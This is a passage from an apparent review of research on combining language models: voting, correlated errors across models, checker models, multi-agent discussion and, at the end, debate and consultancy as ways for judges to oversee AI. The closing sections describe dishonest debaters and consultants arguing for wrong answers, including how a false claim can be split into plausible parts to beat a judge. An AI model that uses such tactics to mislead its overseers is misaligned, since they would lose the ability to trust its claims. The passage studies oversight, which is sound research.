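Agreement among samples is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, generated with prompts written by 53 participants in a graduate course. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of sets, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the relationship was weak. When Ding repeated the main comparison with a fixed prompt, GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, although the two models were equally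 accurate.

Reasoning before answering has two opposite effects on voting. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight samples per problem from two Qwen3 models with reasoning on, and eight with it off. Reasoning made wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match, which makes voting less useful on problems where the model struggles. The chance of a match rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, including from 61% to 74% for the larger model on GPQA. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 tests.

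A better method of choosing among the samples can correct a wrong majority vote only if at least one sample has the right answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, at least one sample had the right answer in only 43% of cases, so no method that only picks from the samples could have corrected the other 57%.

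Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and overrode the vote if at least six of them agreed on a different answer. When the same model produced the extra answers by reasoning again, the vote was almost never overridden. When the extra answers came from running eight programs the model wrote, they corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct vote wrong. Computing an answer with a program probably leads to different mistakes than working it out in prose, but Ma and Zhang did not isolate the cause. The corrections also involved few distinct questions.

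### Nine judges worth two votes

Panels of different models should do better than copies of one model if their errors differ. The usual measure of the difference is the correlation between two models' errors. Mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between two models' marks is then 1 if they err on exactly the same questions and 0 if they err together only as often as chance would produce. For *k* voters, the effective number of votes is

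effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × mean correlation]

The average of *k* correlated votes varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes. This follows from the formula for averaging correlated estimates.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so

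effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

Five judges gave 1.96 effective votes on average. At this correlation, no number of judges could give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each answer to each type of item, separately for items on which people agreed strongly, moderately or weakly, and then simulated the nine votes 10,000 times per item, drawing each vote independently at those rates. The table compares the results on MNLI and three other tests, with 1,000 items each. SNLI is the same task as MNLI with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks which of two hypotheses better explains some events, and in RewardBench, it picks the better of two responses to a user.

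| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of independent voting. It scored below its best member on three tests and a negligible 0.2 points above on the fourth. It still did better than an average member, whose accuracy on MNLI was about 67.5%. A panel therefore gives some protection to a user who doesn't know which model is best.

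The judges all chose the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the items. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling more randomly left the number of effective votes at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

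More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. It did worse than a simple majority on MNLI, and its best result, on AlphaNLI, closed 10.5% of the gap. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy improved the result by at most 0.2 points. Weights designed to offset correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

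Kohli attributes this to the votes themselves, arguing that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about two. That is true of the information shared by the judges, but it understates what weighting can achieve. Giving all the weight to the best judge, for example, would have closed almost half the gap on SNLI. Identifying that judge, though, requires a set of questions with known answers.

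*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Which models make the same mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to choose models that have less in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the features that predict shared errors in more than 350 models. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on Helm, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice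 would give 13%.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and models of similar size also agreed more often.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features. Their estimates imply that on Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models do. This effect is much larger than that of sharing a developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference is 5 points, slightly less than the effect of sharing a developer.

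The questions may explain part of this trend. Accurate models get fewer questions wrong, and the ones they still miss may have a particularly tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The trend is still a problem for anyone building a panel, because the models worth including for their accuracy are also likely to make the same errors.

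Shared errors are also a problem when one model grades others. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the accuracy of weaker models was overestimated, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the same developer as the grader.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. The share of such questions is the *co-failure rate*, and it sets a ceiling:

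highest possible accuracy = 100% − co-failure rate

Neither a vote nor a router, a program that picks which model answers each question, can help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%, so no vote or router could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. A perfect router could therefore have gained 11.2 points, but real routers may gain far less. In a separate test with 15 models, perfect choices would have gained 4.4 points, but none of the four routers Chen tried reliably gained anything.

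The correlation between pairs of models does not determine this ceiling. Suppose two panels of three models each answer four questions:

| Question | Who is wrong in the first panel | Who is wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as expected if errors were independent. All the correlations are therefore zero, and both panels have three effective votes. But the first panel has a ceiling of 75% and the second a ceiling of 100%. Despite its lower ceiling, the first panel's majority vote is right on three questions, while the second's is right on only one. The effective number of votes is useful for detecting duplicates in a panel, but it doesn't predict the panel's accuracy.

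Chen proves the general point about the ceiling for three or more models, and the same difficulty occurs with real models. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the actual rate. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because all the models failed together on only 17 problems, but Chen found a similar discrepancy on programming problems.

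The format of the question also matters. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and had the models write their own answers, no model answered 10 of them (12.7%) correctly, according to a panel of five AI judges. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would miss a given question is about one in three million, so a ceiling of 100% on a multiple-choice test doesn't mean that any model knew the answers.

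### When two models accept the same false claim

The simplest panel has two members: one model makes or accepts a claim, and another checks it. If they disagree, a person can look into it. If both accept a false claim, nobody is alerted. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between these errors is *r*, then

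false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] × √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.4,

false agreement = 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.300 × 0.218 ≈ 0.031

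or about 3.1%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better model accepts 50. With independent errors, the other model would reject 45 of those, but with correlated errors it rejects only about 19.

The formula requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a lower bound that doesn't, which they call the *consistency floor*. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". The models judge each claim separately. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The consistency floor is the share of pairs for which both models accept both claims.

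In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. The floor misses any case in which at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Such a model is wrong about both claims but doesn't contradict itself, so its answers look just like those of a model that is right.

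Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on claims from several datasets. The models tended to say yes too readily, which inflates the floor, so the comparison corrected for this. After the correction, the floor detected 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the floor could prove a rate of only 2% to 11%. A more consistent model contradicts itself less often, so the floor misses more of its errors. The method also needs pairs of claims that cannot both be true, because otherwise accepting both does not show an error.

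They also tried reading the models' beliefs from their internal activations, using simple classifiers called probes. False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% with one type of probe. The improvement came almost entirely from lower error rates, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

### Does a different model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

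For the models that accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the formula shows that reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the second model with one that accepts only 3% lowers it slightly more, to 2.1%. A checker from another family is therefore worth choosing only if it is not much less accurate. In this example, its advantage disappears once it accepts about 8% of false claims instead of 5%. False agreement also ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so knowing whether two models share a family does little to predict how often they will agree on a false claim.

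Kohli's panel showed a similar pattern. Pairs of models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Yet Lu and colleagues found that verification improved results most when the verifier came from a different family. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Their verifiers read another model's solutions and reasoned about them before giving a verdict, and a verifier may be swayed by a solution that resembles its own. In Gorbett and colleagues' test, both models judged the same fixed claims without reasoning first, so neither could favour its own work. The family comparison also used probes instead of written verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may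 be more correlated when one model judges another's writing, in which case switching families could help more.

The studies also use "family" differently. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba made both. Lu and colleagues' clearest contrast was with self-checking, whereas Gorbett and colleagues always paired two different models.

That last difference may matter most, because the largest drop in correlation seems to come from using any second model. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the errors of two samples from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for samples from different models. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other models did. Chen found correlations of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. With Chen's correlations, the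 formula for effective votes gives 1.15 votes for three samples from one model and 1.63 for one sample from each of three different models.

Combining different models improves results when the models are about equally good. In Chen's test on hard multiple-choice questions, three votes from different models beat three from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies of a single model, though the mixture did not reliably beat a team of copies of its best member.

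When the models are not equally good, the weaker ones can outvote the strongest. Chen formed all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, and on hard questions the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. Ma and Zhang found the same problem when a second model could override the first. Help from either of two stronger models sometimes improved the weakest model's answers, but the combination did worse than the stronger model alone. This was true even when the stronger model had only eight samples and the combination used those eight plus 16 from the weakest. Combining the two stronger models did not reliably beat the better one. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a checker by measuring both its accuracy and its overlap with the first model, on the kind of questions it will be used for.

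## Does discussion among models correct their errors?

A vote ignores the reasoning behind each answer, so a model that has found the flaw in everyone else's solution still gets only one vote. Discussion lets it point out the flaw. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although no judge decides it, and call the participating models agents. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe the usual protocol:

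1. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with everyone's previous answers and reasoning, and gives a new answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree.

If the agents still disagree at the end, a majority vote usually decides.

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this protocol in 2023. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, recount that it improved factual and arithmetic answers compared with asking the same model once. But a discussion uses far more computation than a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent samples would use the same number of tokens:

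equivalent samples = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds including the first, and *r* is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model generates. The second term accounts for reading the other agents' answers. If *r* is 0.5, five agents over three rounds use as many tokens as 15 + 20 = 35 samples, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 35 samples.

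Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies of systems in which models communicate. The studies contained 123 comparisons where the system beat a single answer and a baseline using several samples was also reported. In 53 of these, the system's advantage disappeared against that stronger baseline. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of such systems, so the advantage may disappear less often in the literature as a whole.

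### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. They took a vote among five agents' first answers, let the agents discuss their answers, and took a second vote. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
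| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

All of Qwen's loss after two rounds came from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where its score fell from 99% to 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two votes were about equally accurate. Llama lost about 2.5 points even with arithmetic excluded.

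Choi and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model that works like drawing balls from urns. Each agent has an urn with one colour of ball for each possible answer, and it answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three of their five answers will be right, so the average urn will then hold nine balls for the right answer out of 15, still 60%. The share may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but its expected value never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

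Voting improves accuracy in this model. A vote among the five agents' first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, this falls slightly to 67.5% because all five urns have received the same new balls and the agents' errors are now correlated.

The theorem requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true of identical copies at the start. Its more questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a wrong answer is exactly as persuasive as a right one. People who expect discussion to work would reject this assumption, because a valid proof ought to persuade more often than a flawed one. The theorem therefore shows that discussion works only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, which has to be tested by experiment. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents'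 average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that right answers were only slightly more persuasive to these small models.

A second model, in *PACE*, allows for the advantage. If *p* is the share of agents that are right, *c* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and *s* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*

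Discussion raises accuracy only if *p*, the share of agents that start out right, is below *c*/(*c* + *s*), where *c* is the share of wrong agents that discussion corrects and *s* is the share of right agents it misleads. If *c* is 20% and *s* is 10%, the threshold is 67%. A group that starts at 50% accuracy then gains 5 percentage points in the first round, while one that starts at 80% loses 4, even though discussion corrects wrong agents at twice the rate it misleads right ones. The formula unrealistically assumes that *c* and *s* don't depend on how many other agents are right, but it fits a finding in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that discussion tended to help more on harder benchmarks.

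### Why the majority tends to win

In Estornell and Liu's theoretical model, an agent reads a text, infers the idea behind it, and answers according to that idea. Each answer it reads multiplies the odds of one idea against another. Suppose an agent's own reading favours the right idea by 9 to 1, but each wrong answer it reads favours the wrong idea by 2 to 1. After four wrong answers, the odds are 16 to 9 in favour of the wrong idea. If those answers came from copies of one model that all made the same mistake, the agent has counted that mistake four times.

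Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model:

- As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes their leading idea approaches zero.
- As the number of similar answers grows, the idea they share outweighs everything else the agent has read, including the question.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower their expected accuracy at the end of the discussion.

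The first two results describe the limit of very large groups, but most experiments use three to six agents. All three results assume that what an agent reads affects its answer only through the idea it infers. The theory therefore doesn't account for an agent that could recognise that the four answers came from one source and discount them. But a test with real models showed the predicted tendency. The more of the 11 answers in the prompt agreed, the more likely a model was to give the same answer.

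Discussion still beat a single answer in most of the experiments. Ten rounds of discussion among six copies of GPT-3.5, for example, raised the model's arithmetic score from 53% to 88%. The reported results do not include a score for a vote on the copies' first answers, so some or all of that gain may have come from having six attempts rather than from discussion.

### What changes when agents read one another

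In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared discussion among agents with reflection alone. They used 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and policy judgments, and requests that a model may need to refuse. Three copies of a small open model answered each question and then discussed it for three rounds. In the control, the same agents also revised their answers for three rounds, but each saw only its own previous response.

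| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: discussion minus vote on first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers: discussion minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Changed answers fixed before the agent wrote any reasoning: discussion | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same: reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

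The first two rows cover only multiple-choice questions that have a reference answer and to which every agent gave a readable response. Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Discussion led to clearly higher accuracy than reflection only for Llama, mainly because reflecting alone lowered Llama's accuracy.

For the last two rows, Batra and colleagues reran each response in which an agent had changed its answer. They stopped the agent after it had read the messages but before it had written any reasoning, and made it answer at once. In discussion, about half to two-thirds of these forced answers matched the new answer the agent had given in the original run. The agent's written reasoning was therefore often a justification for a change it had already made.

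An early change isn't necessarily bad, because a good argument can be convincing on first reading. The other agents' reasoning without their final answers shifted Qwen's preference by 1.31 on the log-odds scale, while the answers alone shifted it by 0.59. All three models also gave more weight to a source's good track record than to a professor's title, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a source with no description.

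The agents became less independent the longer they talked. Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. The three agents then had 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. In the shorter discussions that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the agents settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

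Unanimity after a discussion is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than unanimity before it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, five agents agreed on a wrong answer after discussion on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. False unanimity also makes later checks that rely on disagreement less useful. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a verification step corrected errors when it came before the discussion but had no effect afterwards, because by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A designer who wants both discussion and verification should verify first, or at least keep the agents' original answers.

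A model that switches to other agents' wrong answer may still hold the information behind its original one. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), scripted agents unanimously gave a wrong answer to questions that depended on an intermediate fact. When a model switched to that answer, its internal activations often still represented the fact behind its first answer. How readily a model switched depended on the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B switched on 8% of questions when the prompt showed its earlier answer, but on 89% when that answer was hidden.

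Larger, newer models may be less likely to change their answers during discussion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B discussed 50 political and social questions. In every group, an agent's first and last choices matched in over 90% of comparisons. Yet agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to look for common ground, and in only 10% to 19% when told to challenge each other. Reported agreement depended far more on the agents' instructions than on any change in position. The questions have no right answers, so the results can't show whether the agents should have changed their minds more often.

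### When every agent starts from the same slanted prompt

Bias reinforcement occurs when discussion strengthens a bias that the agents already share. The wording of a question can introduce such a bias. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give the example of MSG, a flavour enhancer that is safe in small doses according to scientific consensus. If a user asks what health risks MSG has been scientifically proven to cause, the question presupposes that there are some, and a model is more likely to list alleged harms than to dispute the premise.

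If five agents receive this prompt, each may independently list harms. In the next round, each reads four other lists that seem to confirm its own, although all five repeat the same assumption from the prompt. Adding agents or rounds repeats the assumption without adding evidence for it. Removing the slant before the agents answer, for instance by asking what current evidence shows about MSG, avoids this problem.

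The bias can also come from the model. *When Debate Fails*, by Oh, Jeong and colleagues, reports that in strategic games, discussion among copies of one model can amplify that model's biases. To counter this, they vary the prompts so that the copies approach the problem differently. A mathematical model in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a whole group will adopt a bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how biased the agents are initially and how random their answers are.

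### Sceptics, advocates and auditors

Giving copies of a model different roles can also make them behave differently. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate looked for support, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered the whole claim. Each answered separately, read the others' arguments and answered again.

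Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single model's to 8.5 points above it. However, the single model was the weaker GPT-5 mini, so the roles may not have caused the gains. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel scored 1.3 points below a stronger reasoning model.

The roles seem to have worked mainly by making the panel stricter or more lenient. On a dataset of AI-generated answers, the panel caught 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported claims than the single model did, but accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. In the second round, agents usually wrote arguments very similar to the earlier ones. Panels leaned toward rejection when the sceptic spoke first and toward acceptance when the advocate did. A sceptic is therefore useful when a model accepts too many claims, but can make an overly strict model worse.

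Ji also had a model study the panel's failures and rewrite the role prompts. A new sceptic prompt raised accuracy on 120 test items by 5.8 points, and by 5.0 when the test was repeated. The first gain was not statistically significant after correction for the seven prompts tested. The panel got 49 of the 120 items wrong with every version of the prompts.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether computation is better used for roles, repeated answers or a larger model. They gave every method the same evidence on 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. In their role-based procedure, the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each support their findings with quotations, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes without seeing how the advocate or challenger interpreted it. The advocate and the challenger never read each other's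 work, so the Tribunal tests roles without discussion.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One 9-billion-parameter model | 186 |
| One 27-billion-parameter model from the same family | 156 |
| Vote of five by the 9-billion model | 196 |
| 9-billion model, with the Tribunal's verdict replacing its own where there was one | 195 |
| Tribunal alone | 153 to 164 |

The larger model scored lower because it abstained far more often, and it was no more accurate when it did decide. Used alone, the Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims. As a second stage, it improved results about as much as four extra votes, at a similar cost, and left a record of quotations that a person can check. A larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

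These results don't mean that larger models are generally worse for fact-checking, because the evidence was in the prompt and a larger model's greater knowledge helped little. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions from memory. In that experiment, one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model beat every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, including discussion.

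### When discussion does better

Discussion can help most when agents have different evidence. If they all have the same evidence, discussion can't add any, though it may still help an agent notice something it overlooked. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested discussion among five agents who had partly different evidence about four candidates. The evidence that all five could see favoured the wrong candidate, so they had to pool the rest to find the right one.

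One copy of Llama-3.1-8B with all the evidence chose the correct candidate 92.5% of the time. When the evidence was split among five agents that discussed it, they chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. They still did far better than a vote with a similar budget and no communication, which was correct 1% of the time. But every agent mentioned all the evidence that it alone had in only 6% of cases, and most had chosen the wrong candidate before reading any other agent's message. For a small model like this, requiring each agent to list its evidence before giving an opinion might work better than open discussion.

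Combining different models can also bring in different knowledge, but much of the benefit comes from the combination and little from the discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round discussion among three small models with a vote among nine samples from the same models. Mixed teams often beat their best member by 10 points or more, but the vote was usually slightly more accurate than the discussion and used less compute. Discussion was reliably more accurate in only one arrangement, by 2.8 points.

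Discussion can even remove the advantage of a mixed team. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one member of a team of Qwen and Llama agents had the right answer to 74.7% of difficult knowledge questions before discussion and 65.0% after it. When the agents revised their answers alone instead, the figure rose to 81.3%.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame failures of multi-agent debate on the rules of discussion. They paired different models to detect mistakes in AI-written answers. If each pair had always adopted the judgment of whichever member was right, it would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. When the models sought consensus, the stronger one often abandoned a correct judgment, and the pair performed close to the average of its two members.

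In an alternative protocol, each model adds evidence the other has missed, concedes points the other has right and looks for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checks that quotations match the source, and one model then decides from the transcript. This was the only protocol tested that beat the stronger model working alone, on average across six pairs of models. With equal token budgets, it also beat self-consistency and voting.

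This is good evidence that the rules matter, at least for finding mistakes. But the main score counts missed errors more heavily than false alarms, so part of the gain could come from flagging more answers as wrong. Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration does at least as well as competition, but the proof assumes that the agents aim to provide useful information, which a prompt can't guarantee.

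Zhu and colleagues tried to give right answers more influence by drawing ten answers from a model and starting the discussion with the five most varied. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of discussions that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. Yet on MMLU as a whole, accuracy was about two points lower than with a simple vote, perhaps because choosing for variety discards repeated answers, which are often right.

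They then retrained the agents to state how confident they were and to take one another's confidence into account. In terms of the urn, a confident answer adds more balls. If confident answers are right more often, the expected share of right balls rises with each round. With both changes, discussion beat a simple vote for both models on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The discussions used more computation than the vote, and this safeguard is not purely procedural because it requires retraining. But the result shows that discussion can improve answers when agents have a reliable signal of who is right.

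Models can save computation by discussing only disputed questions. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) uses models from different families, accepts their answer when they largely agree, and starts a discussion when they don't. The paper attributes its gains to this selectivity, which also keeps models from talking one another out of answers they reached independently. If the models all begin with the same wrong answer, though, they don't discuss it and the error remains.

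## Does debate before a judge help the judge find the truth?

Judged debate differs from discussion in that the models argue for opposing answers and a separate human or AI judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
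2. They take turns making statements that support their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train models. If developers reward a model for winning debates, it should learn to give answers it can defend, and users can then use its answers without holding a debate each time.

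### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to defend

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The opponent asks for the subtotals of the first and second halves. If the total is false, either at least one subtotal is false or the judge can see at once that the two don't add up to 50,000. The opponent picks a false subtotal and asks for the subtotals of its two halves. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up. A debater who had given the true total could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

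This example shows how a judge can settle a question too big to work through alone, and complexity theory has a general version of the result. A judge working from a single written proof can certify answers only to problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that a debate lets the same judge certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, provided the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe it is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

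The result assumes that the opponent can always find the false step and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. Both assumptions can fail. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into so many plausible parts that the opponent can tell something is wrong but can't say where. And if the judge has a bias, a debater can win by appealing to it.

The debaters are often two copies of one model, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge and differ only in their goals. Opposite goals help when one copy can detect a flaw that the other has an incentive to hide, but not when neither copy has the correct answer.

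### Consultancy and hidden evidence

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, the judge may question it, and nobody opposes it. In most experiments the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. Judges have done worse with such consultants than with debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

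This comparison is a good test of what happens when a model tries to mislead, but it can make debate look useful even when the judge would do better to accept the model's own answer. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it can choose its own answer. A debate with assigned sides that left judges 70% accurate could beat ordinary consultancy and still be worse than asking the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for the answer it came up with.

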